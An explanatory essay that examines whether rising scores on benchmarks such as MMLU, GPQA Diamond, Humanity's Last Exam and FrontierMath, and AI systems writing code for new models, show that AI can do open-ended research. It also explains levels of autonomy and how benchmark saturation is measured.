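# Do benchmark scores and AI-built AI show that AI systems can do research?

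## What is being claimed, and what would count as doing research?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to a prompt. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, first offered these programs as chatbots. They now also offer them as systems that write and run software and work for hours at a stretch. Two claims about such systems bear on whether artificial intelligence (AI) can do research.

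One claim is that AI models can answer questions at the edge of what human experts know. Developers mostly make it in numbers, by publishing a batch of test scores with each new model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, for instance, it reported about twice the previous model's score on a test of scientific work, according to R&D World. Anthropic has also put the expectation behind the scores into words. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, quoted the company's advice to the White House science office in March 2025, which forecast systems "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines" by late 2026 or early 2027. (That was a forecast. It did not describe any model then on sale.)

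The other claim is that AI models now do much of the work of building the next models. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern".

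### From the claims to "AI can do research"

Neither claim says outright that AI systems can do research. To get there from the test scores, a reader needs something like this:

1. A model scores as well as experts do on questions that only experts can answer.
2. The score reflects knowledge and reasoning, and leaked answers or faults in the test do not explain it.
3. Anyone who can answer such questions can do research in the field.
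4. So the model can do research.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which is a decent rule of thumb for people. A chemist who can answer very hard questions about reaction mechanisms has usually spent years in a laboratory learning to choose workable problems and spot a spoiled experiment, so the answers are a sign of those skills too. A language model learned to answer the questions in a different way, so the same answers are a much less reliable sign of what else it can do. It may have the other skills, but the score alone is weak evidence either way.

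The gap has a precedent. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, points out that by 2018 language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Anthropic's own wording is also more careful than premise 3. The company describes reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data, the task in the CORE-Bench test, as a prerequisite for original research. A system can meet that prerequisite and still lack everything else original research requires.

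The inference from AI-built AI runs differently:

1. AI systems do a large share of the work of building new AI models.
2. Building new AI models is research.
3. The share that AI systems do includes the part that makes the work research.
4. So AI systems can do research.

Here too the argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is easy to miss because nobody states it. Premise 2 is also only half true. Anthropic divides the building of a model into engineering (writing code, setting up the computing infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, working out which ideas to try next). A system could write nearly all of the code while people still did nearly all of the research in this sense. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain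 in its judgement about which goals to choose. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that its coding agents produce.

Anthropic responds that paradigm-shifting ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which is the kind of work Claude does well. If the company is right, AI systems could drive a great deal of progress without ever having good research judgement. This is a serious argument about the speed of progress, but it tells us much less about whether AI systems can do research, because a few decisions that take little time can determine whether the rest of the work is worth doing. A team that picks a hopeless problem gains nothing from flawless execution. Anthropic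 says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the missing judgement.

### Models, agents and tests

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Software gives the model a task, the model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a program, and the software executes the command and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model ends the task or hits a limit. Most of the AI systems that developers use in their own research are agents.

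A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing AI systems. In SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, the model receives a real codebase and bug report and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. The *harness* is the software around the model during a test, which determines its tools, memory, instructions and number of attempts. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, so a score describes the model and harness together.

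Benchmark tasks also differ in how much they leave open. A closed-ended question has an answer fixed in advance, so it can be marked by a program or against an answer key. An open-ended problem has no answer key, so whoever works on it must also decide what would count as an answer, what evidence would support it, and when to stop.

Much of what developers test lies in between. With each new release, Anthropic gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model may use any method, but Anthropic has already set the goal and the measure of success. To illustrate the gap between this kind of task and a researcher's daily work, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) contrasts adjusting a small, old language model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million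 lines of code and with no clear criterion of success.

### The stages of research

Research in most fields goes through the same stages, usually more than once and rarely in order. The table compares these stages with what happens in a typical benchmark task with a fixed score.

| Stage | What the researcher does | In a task with a fixed score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Decides which question deserves the time and money | The test's makers choose it |
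| Forming hypotheses | Proposes possible answers or explanations | The model does some of this if the task allows several methods |
| Designing tests | Decides what evidence would tell the hypotheses apart | The test's makers supply the final measure; the model may add checks of its own |
| Carrying them out | Writes the code, runs the experiment, collects the data | The model does this |
| Judging results | Decides whether a result is real, a fluke or a mistake | The scoring rule has the last word |
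| Changing course | Revises the idea, drops it or starts again | The model may switch methods, but the goal stays put |
| Writing up | Explains the work so that others can check it | Seldom part of the task |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, drew up a more detailed breakdown of research at frontier AI companies, with six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) split into more than sixty tasks. Its researchers had first looked at O*NET, the standard American database of jobs and their tasks, but found its entry for computer research scientists too vague to use. They worried that forecasters extend whichever trend is easiest to measure and overlook the parts of research that nobody measures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, are similarly concerned that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which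 may not reflect how far AI has automated the actual work.

An incident at Anthropic illustrates these stages. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one environment setting after another, isolated the debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. Claude formed hypotheses, tested them and judged the results, which covers much of what the table lists. But the engineer supplied the problem, and the signal was unmistakable because a job either crashes or does not. There is no such signal for a question like why one training method produces better models than another.

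Requiring a system to cover the whole table before it counts as doing research would be too strict. Doctoral students often get their problem from a supervisor, and we still say they are doing research. Anthropic describes a similar progression among its own staff: new employees carry out tasks that somebody else specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

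The middle level is a reasonable standard. A system does *open-ended research* when it chooses hypotheses, determines what evidence would settle them, and can identify when to stop or start over, without a person making those decisions for it. Choosing the problem as well goes beyond this standard. Running an experiment someone else designed is valuable to a research project but falls below it.

### Five levels of claim

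Statements about AI in research also differ in how much they leave to people.

| Level | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI assists | Speeds up parts of a task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| 2. AI executes a specified task | Completes a well-defined piece of work | Choose the task, say what counts as done, fit the pieces together |
| 3. AI leads under supervision | Completes most of a task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
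| 4. AI works alone | Finds the problem, works out a solution, tests it and puts it to use | Little or nothing within that work |
| 5. AI progress sustains itself | Builds more capable systems, which build more capable ones in turn | At most oversee the process |

The lower four levels in the table roughly follow Epoch AI's scale for rating single tasks, which runs from 0 (no use of AI) to 5 (autonomous). Anthropic uses that scale for its own figures. Level 5 in the table has no counterpart on Epoch AI's scale, because that level describes a whole process over several generations of models.

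OpenAI's research intern belongs at level 2, because the company defines it as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that chief executive Sam Altman set this goal in October 2025 and distinguished it from "a legitimate AI researcher", which he thought plausible by March 2028. OpenAI says even that later system is meant to work under human supervision, so the goal as stated does not require level 4.

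The step from level 3 to level 4 is larger than it looks, because supervisors can do much of the research without it being obvious. A supervisor who rejects nine attempts and approves the tenth has done the judging, even if the AI produced all ten. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important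 contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Level 5 does not follow automatically from level 4. AI systems might do every task alone and still run short of computing power, or each improvement might be harder to get than the last. Epoch AI notes that a self-reinforcing speed-up could also start before full automation, through systems that help researchers a great deal.

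Confusion starts when a claim that is true at one level is repeated as if it were true at a higher one. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explained what Anthropic means by "leads": a person makes a general request and supervises, and Claude does most of the task. The company also reported that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas it measured. This is a level 3 claim about individual tasks. Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* kept "leads" in quotation marks. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* said that Claude was "directing" more than a quarter of the company's research and development, and two sentences later that humans provide "supervision and direction". Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives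 over 25% of its research and development*, published by Bloomberg, described the work as "driven by" Claude. The headline of Raj's *AI is now building AI* left out the supervisor, although the article gave Anthropic's definition correctly. Someone who read only the headlines could easily have concluded that Claude was working at level 4 or 5.

Technical terms can also be broad. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, applies the term "AI R&D automation" to any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development, so a helpful code assistant at level 1 qualifies.

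### Recursive self-improvement

The most troublesome term is *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which AI systems design and develop their own more capable successors. Companies and researchers disagree about how much human help the process may include. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. Ghaffary's looser definition for Bloomberg allows "little to no help from humans". OpenAI uses both "RSI" and "full RSI" without defining either. A preprint from researchers in China, which Live Science described in *Could AI ever build itself?*, sorts systems into five levels of self-improvement, with people still leading development at the lower ones.

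Some companies define recursive self-improvement loosely, counting any AI contribution to improving models, according to the Associated Press report *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* in the Los Angeles Times. By that standard, it is years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", which sounds like the strict definition. He then clarified that the process was not yet fully automated, and might be by the end of the year, "but not later" than 2027.

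## What do the hardest knowledge tests ask, and how fast have scores risen?

The argument from test scores works only if models do as well as experts on questions that only experts can answer. MMLU, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and FrontierMath Tier 4 show what such questions look like and how quickly models learned to answer them. These four benchmarks came out between 2020 and 2025, and all their questions are closed-ended.

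### How the makers built the tests

MMLU is the oldest and easiest of the four. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Every question has four options, so guessing yields 25%, and the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. Untrained people hired through Amazon's crowdsourcing service scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, combining top candidates' scores on the real exams with educated guesses where they had no such scores.

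GPQA followed in November 2023. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, David Rein and colleagues had experts write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that skilled people from other fields would get wrong even after half an hour or more on the web. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions. According to *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, expert checkers answered these correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. A program marks the answers. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so a model can score below chance.

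Sources give different scores for human experts on GPQA. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% for people with a PhD in the field and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives 69.7% for experts, and the website LabIndex gives 81.3% on the Diamond subset. Some of the difference probably comes from confusing the full set with the subset. Rein and colleagues' selection method also raises the experts' score on the subset, because it only includes questions that experts answered correctly. When models overtook experts depends on which figure is used. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 73.2% in Vals AI's runs, which is above 65% and 69.7% but below 81.3%. OpenAI's later o3 scored 84.1%, above all three.

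The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI jointly released HLE in January 2025. Together with the HLE Contributors Consortium, they described the test in a 2026 *Nature* article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. HLE has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

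About a quarter of HLE's questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each. The rest require a short, exact answer. Around 14% of all questions include an image. The rules prohibited open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields checked the submissions in two rounds, though the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. The organisers mark a model's answers by using another model, o3-mini, to compare each one with the key.

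The main text and methods of the *Nature* article give no score for human test-takers. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) says that experts score around 90% in their own fields, and *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning in language models, puts human experts above 90%. Neither names a study. These figures are also hard to reconcile with the organisers' own audit, which put expert disagreement at 15.4% of the public set, because an expert who rejects the official answer that often could not score 90%. HLE therefore has no reliable human baseline, and claims that a model has "passed the experts" on it are unsupported.

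FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, written and vetted by professional mathematicians. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Tier 4 started with 50 problems. Epoch AI corrected or removed faulty ones in June 2026, leaving 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Two of the 43 are public.

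On FrontierMath, a model can run Python code while it works. It then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model that computed a few cases and guessed the pattern correctly would earn the same point as one that proved its answer.

Epoch AI gives no human score for Tier 4 and instead describes its difficulty by how long experts take to solve the problems. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's newsletter post *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4 set, along with their solutions.

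### A sample question

One sample HLE question printed by the Center for AI Safety and colleagues is from computer science and can be restated as a game with two tokens. The game is played on a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. A red token and a blue token start at the two ends of one line. At each step, a randomly chosen token moves to a random neighbour of the point where the *other* token sits. It may land where it already was. The test-taker must identify the family of graphs for which this process always ends up with every allowed placement equally likely, wherever the tokens started.

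The question offers five families. Some of them are *connected*, which means that a path leads from any point to any other. Some are *bipartite*, which means that the points fall into two sides and every line runs from one side to the other. A solution goes like this:

1. Suppose all placements are equally likely at some moment. Then, wherever blue is, red is equally likely to be on each of blue's neighbours. Moving red to a random one of those neighbours changes nothing, so the placements stay equally likely.
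2. What remains is whether the tokens can get from any placement to any other. If the graph is in separate pieces, they cannot.
3. In a bipartite graph they cannot either. Red always lands on a neighbour of blue's point, so if blue is on the right, red lands on the left, and neither token ever changes sides.
4. In a connected graph that is not bipartite, some loop has an odd number of lines, and by going round it the tokens can swap places. So every placement is within reach.

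The answer is the family of all connected non-bipartite graphs. Two of the wrong options are traps. One leaves out "connected", and the other is the family of connected graphs in which every point has three lines, which includes some bipartite graphs.

Anyone trained in probability will recognise the first step as a standard check, and the rest requires more care than invention. The five options also make the question easier by indicating that connectedness and bipartiteness matter. A mathematician who came across this process during research would have to suspect that without help.

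Other HLE questions need almost no reasoning. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A model can't deduce the number, so it needs to know the anatomy already.

### Choosing questions that models fail

The HLE organisers tested each proposed question on leading models before any person reviewed it. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered correctly, since that might be a lucky guess. The models were GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, plus two more OpenAI models for questions without images. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers and organisers then cut these to about 6,000 candidates, and finally to 2,500 public questions and a private set.

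GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished test because the organisers had removed nearly every question it could answer. It did not score exactly zero because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues acknowledge that the low starting scores are partly by design, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions and model A can answer 500 of them. The makers discard those 500 and build a test from the rest, so A scores 0%. Model B can also answer 500 of the original 1,000, so it is no better than A, but it knows somewhat different things:

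- If 450 of B's 500 are questions that A could answer too, the other 50 are on the test, and B scores 50 out of 500, or 10%.
- If only 250 of B's 500 overlap with A's, B scores 250 out of 500, or 50%.

In both cases the score rises from zero without any gain in ability.

HLE looks closer to the case with the large overlap. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that took no part in the selection, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released after the test came out, scored 7.8%. So the questions were hard for other models too, and the selection can probably explain only the first several points of the rise. Scores of 38% or 48% must come from greater ability or from the questions having been public since January 2025.

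Rein and colleagues instead chose the questions in GPQA Diamond by testing them on people. They left out questions that most non-experts got right, so the 34% that Artificial Analysis reports for non-experts is a poor guide to how hard the science is.

### The score history

The table below shows scores on each test from its launch, or from the oldest comparable score, to late 2026. It separates runs with tools from runs without them, and company-reported scores from independent ones. The Vals AI rows use the model's date, not the test date, because Vals AI often tested older models later.

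Some rows use second-hand sources. The website LLM Reference copies results of Epoch AI's own runs from Epoch's data files. Its *GPQA* page has the results for GPQA Diamond, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4* page has those for the mathematics problems. The Center for AI Safety's results of January 2026 come from a South Korean newspaper report, *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제* (전, 2026). The launch score for Tier 4 is from a prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the score for GPT-5.2 Pro is from the news site AIgazine. The figure of over 90% on MMLU is from the preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and Gemini 3 Pro's Tier 4 score is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

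| Test | Date | Model | Score | Tools | Who ran it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Sept 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | None | Test's makers | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| MMLU | By Jan 2025 | Best models | Over 90% | Not stated | Not stated | *Humanity's Last Exam* |
| GPQA Diamond | Older than the test | GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | None | Independent | Vals AI |
| GPQA Diamond | May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.3% | None | Independent | Vals AI |
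| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | None | Independent | Vals AI |
| GPQA Diamond | Aug 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.8% | Not stated | Epoch AI | LLM Reference |
| GPQA Diamond | Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.4% | Not stated | Epoch AI | LLM Reference |
| HLE | Jan 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | None | Test's makers | Center for AI Safety and colleagues |
| HLE | Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | None | Test's makers | Center for AI Safety and colleagues |
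| HLE | Jan 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | Not stated | Center for AI Safety | 전 |
| HLE | Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | Not stated | Not stated | Live Science |
| Tier 4, original | July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.25% | Not stated | Not stated | Manifold |
| Tier 4, original | Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Python | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
| Tier 4, original | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Python | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
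| Tier 4, original | Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Not stated | Not stated | AIgazine |
| Tier 4, corrected | June 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 19.5% | Python | Epoch AI | LLM Reference |
| Tier 4, corrected | Aug 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Python | Epoch AI | LLM Reference |
| Tier 4 | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Not stated | OpenAI (company-reported) | OpenAI |
| Tier 4, corrected | Sept 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | Python | Epoch AI | LLM Reference |

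Scores rose faster on the newer tests. Models took up to four years to get from 44% to over 90% on MMLU. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose from GPT-4o's 50% to Gemini 3 Pro's 92% in about eighteen months. On Tier 4, the record rose from 6% to nearly 98% in under fourteen months.

Part of that last rise comes from changes to the test, because a strong model loses points on faulty problems that a weak one would have missed anyway. Comparing models on the corrected set alone is safer. On that set, GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scored 19.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% less than a year later. Both took the same problems, so most of the gain must come from the models and how much computing they used, unless solutions had leaked.

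When HLE launched, its makers wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, Live Science reports, but the best score in mid-February 2026 was still 48.4%.

Company-reported scores mostly agree with independent ones where both exist. OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4, and Epoch AI's figure is 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Moonshot reported 93.5% on GPQA Diamond for its model Kimi K3, and Epoch AI measured 93.1%, according to LLM Reference.

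Scores from two independent runs can differ by much more. GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% on GPQA Diamond when the UK AI Security Institute tested it and 86.6% when Vals AI did, perhaps because the testers let the model reason for different lengths of time. That gap is larger than the gain from one generation of models to the next at the top of the table, so scores from different testers are poor evidence of a trend unless the change is very large.

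Web access did not change the score in the one direct comparison Epoch AI reported. Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro on the original Tier 4 set twice, once in a web app with search and once in Epoch's usual set-up. The model solved 13% of the problems each time, but not all the same ones, and 17% in at least one of the two runs. The test is so small that each problem is worth about two percentage points, so a lead of one or two problems means little.

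### Which tests still have room at the top

MMLU and GPQA Diamond are saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish them. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models for this reason. The ten best models it tested are within 2.3 percentage points of each other, or about five questions. When the UK AI Security Institute ran the test, Gemini 3 Pro's score had a standard error of 1.8 points from chance variation alone.

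Tier 4 is saturated at the very top because one model has solved every private problem, but it can still separate the other models. In the Epoch AI runs that LLM Reference lists, Gemini 4 Argon scored 78% in October 2026, and Grok 4.7 scored 17.1% in September. Models that their companies all describe as "frontier" can therefore differ widely on hard mathematics even when they score about the same on GPQA Diamond, where Grok 4.7 scored 92.7%.

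Scores on HLE were still well below the test's ceiling in September 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the full test among its legacy evaluations by October 2026 and used a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

### What a high HLE score would mean

The January 2025 preprint presented HLE as the last closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. The later *Nature* abstract omits that claim, and the article rarely uses the full name "Humanity's Last Exam".

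The Center for AI Safety and colleagues write that a high score on HLE would demonstrate cutting-edge scientific knowledge and expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions. They add that it would not by itself suggest "autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". They describe HLE as a test of structured academic problems, not open-ended research or creative problem-solving, and hope it will speed the move to tests of more open-ended abilities.

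"Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE) rejects the inference from expert answers to research ability, even though its creators have the most to gain from that claim. They required every question to have a known answer, which excluded problems where the hard part is finding out whether an answer exists.

Models can also be badly overconfident on HLE questions. When the HLE organisers asked each model how confident it was in its answer, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was above 70 percentage points for most models and 50 for GPT-5. A confident wrong answer can do more harm in research than in an exam, because it can waste months of work that depends on it.

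## What does it mean to say that a test is saturated?

Researchers use the word "saturated" in three senses, and a test can be saturated in one sense but not in another.

In the simplest sense, a test is saturated once models score above a fixed mark. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026), a blog post about a paper co-written with Duygu Ataman, sets the mark at 80% correct. The paper covered 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used on their models. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had passed 80%. The other 25 were mostly new, with 60% dating from 2025 and 32% from 2024. The rule is easy to apply, but the 80% mark is arbitrary. After OpenAI's o3 passed it on GPQA Diamond, later models reached 96%, so the test could still separate better models from worse ones.

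Other researchers call a test saturated once models match people. This definition has the same weakness, because GPQA still distinguished between models for at least a year after o1 passed some of the published expert scores. It also requires a trustworthy human score, which HLE doesn't have.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the third sense, calling a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models and their scores are close to the maximum. This sense is the most useful of the three for reading a table of scores, because it indicates when a difference between two models' scores no longer means anything.

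### Saturation and stagnation

A test can fail to rank the best models without being saturated. Suppose the five best models all score about 30% because none of them can do the hard part. The test can't rank them, but a better model could score 70% next year. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation*. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026), a set of slides on the same study, gives the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles on which models were stuck until a new kind of model made progress.

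It is often hard to tell which of the two has happened, because few benchmarks have a good estimate of their real ceiling. The index that Akhtar and colleagues built to measure saturation has the same problem.

### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth best with the gap that chance alone might produce. Scores are fractions between 0 and 1. The best score is *s1*, the score of the *k*-th best model (normally the fifth) is *sk*, and the number of questions is *n*.

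1. The standard error of one score, which is its typical chance variation, is SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α ). With α = 1 this is the textbook formula. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, which replaces the number of questions with its square root.
2. The standard error of the gap combines the two models' errors: SE(gap) = √( s1(1 − s1)/n^α + sk(1 − sk)/n^α ).
3. The gap is then expressed in standard errors: R = (s1 − sk) / SE(gap).
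4. The index is S = exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bands: very low (under 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high.

Suppose a test has 198 questions, the same number as GPQA Diamond. If the best model scores 0.96 and the fifth best scores 0.94, the best model answered about four more questions correctly.

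| Setting | Questions the formula counts | SE of the gap | R | S | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1 | 0.308 | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |
| α = 0.5 | 14.1 | 0.082 | 0.24 | 0.94 | Very high |
| α = 1 | 198 | 0.022 | 0.91 | 0.43 | Moderate |

The models and the test are the same in every row. At the default setting, the formula treats 198 questions as if there were only 14, so a four-question gap looks like pure noise. At the textbook setting, the gap is a little under one standard error. That is still weak evidence that one model is better, but the test drops two bands.

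The choice of exponent, α, also changes how saturated a real test appears. Akhtar and colleagues list the top five scores on GPQA Diamond from an earlier generation of models, which range from 82.9% to 87.7%. For these scores and the test's 198 questions, their formula gives about 0.88 (high saturation) at α = 0.5 and about 0.16 (low saturation) at α = 1.

Akhtar and colleagues made this choice because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and at full size the largest would have such small standard errors that they could hardly ever count as saturated. The textbook formula also leaves out some noise, such as differences in how testers set up a run, but nothing connects that noise to the square root of the number of questions. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, though both models answered the same questions, and a question-by-question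 comparison would usually be more sensitive.

The formula's default understates how far apart the top models are on HLE. In the study's data, the top five models' scores span 11.4 points, which gives R = 1.23 and S = 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as substantial separation, but HLE fails the conventional significance test they also offer, which treats two models as alike unless R exceeds 1.96. It fails because the formula counts HLE's 2,500 questions as 50. Counting all 2,500 would put the gap at nearly nine standard errors.

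In the study's sensitivity check, changing α from 0.5 to 1 left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same band. Using the top three models instead of the top five left only 48.3% in the same band. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. So the index is decent evidence that one test is more saturated than another, but poor evidence that any given test is "highly saturated".

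The index also measures only half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the formula never compares that score with an outside ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, gets an index of 0.99 at scores around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, but they had to look at the scores as well as the index to tell.

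### What 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them drawn from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A group of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and known faults. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

The count of 29 depends on the default exponent. Raising α to 1 would shrink every standard error and therefore lower every index, so the count could only stay the same or fall.

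Age and size had the most consistent links with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is modest, and Akhtar and colleagues say that the age trend on its own is not statistically significant. They suggest that developers keep tuning their models to familiar tests until the scores are close together, but they can't separate this from other causes. Models have also improved, and tests from 2019 were written to challenge the models of that time.

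Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula includes the number of questions. If the invented test above had 10,000 questions and the same two scores, S would fall from 0.94 to 0.66 at the default setting. This drop makes sense, because a longer test can detect smaller differences. But the study would have found some link between size and saturation even if size had no effect on how models' scores develop.

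Tests written by experts resisted saturation better than others of a similar age. Tests with free-form answers saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones.

Many benchmark makers keep their questions private so that models can't learn the answers. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and rejected the idea that public ones saturate faster.

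The data can't support anything so firm, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. The strongest possible evidence for secrecy would be that none of the four was saturated and all 29 saturated benchmarks were public. But even if secrecy made no difference, four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time and all saturated about 5% of the time. A two-sided Fisher's exact test adds these probabilities and gives p ≈ 0.11, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. So comparing only whether benchmarks were saturated could not have found a protective effect, however strong it was. Comparing their index values is more sensitive, but with four private benchmarks it would reliably detect only a very large effect.

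The study therefore leaves open whether secrecy slows saturation. It would be odd to judge secrecy by that alone, though, because the purpose of hiding the answers is to make sure that any rise in scores comes from better models. A private test whose scores rise for that reason has worked as intended.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The highest score that a fully competent system could get on a benchmark, called the *noise ceiling*, is often below 100% because some answers in the key are wrong or ambiguous. If 10 of 100 official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, unless the marking is lenient.

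Wrong answer keys also narrow the gaps between models' scores. Suppose two models would score 90% and 80% on a clean test. If a fifth of the keys are wrong and neither model happens to match them, the scores fall to 72% and 64%, and the gap between them shrinks from ten points to eight.

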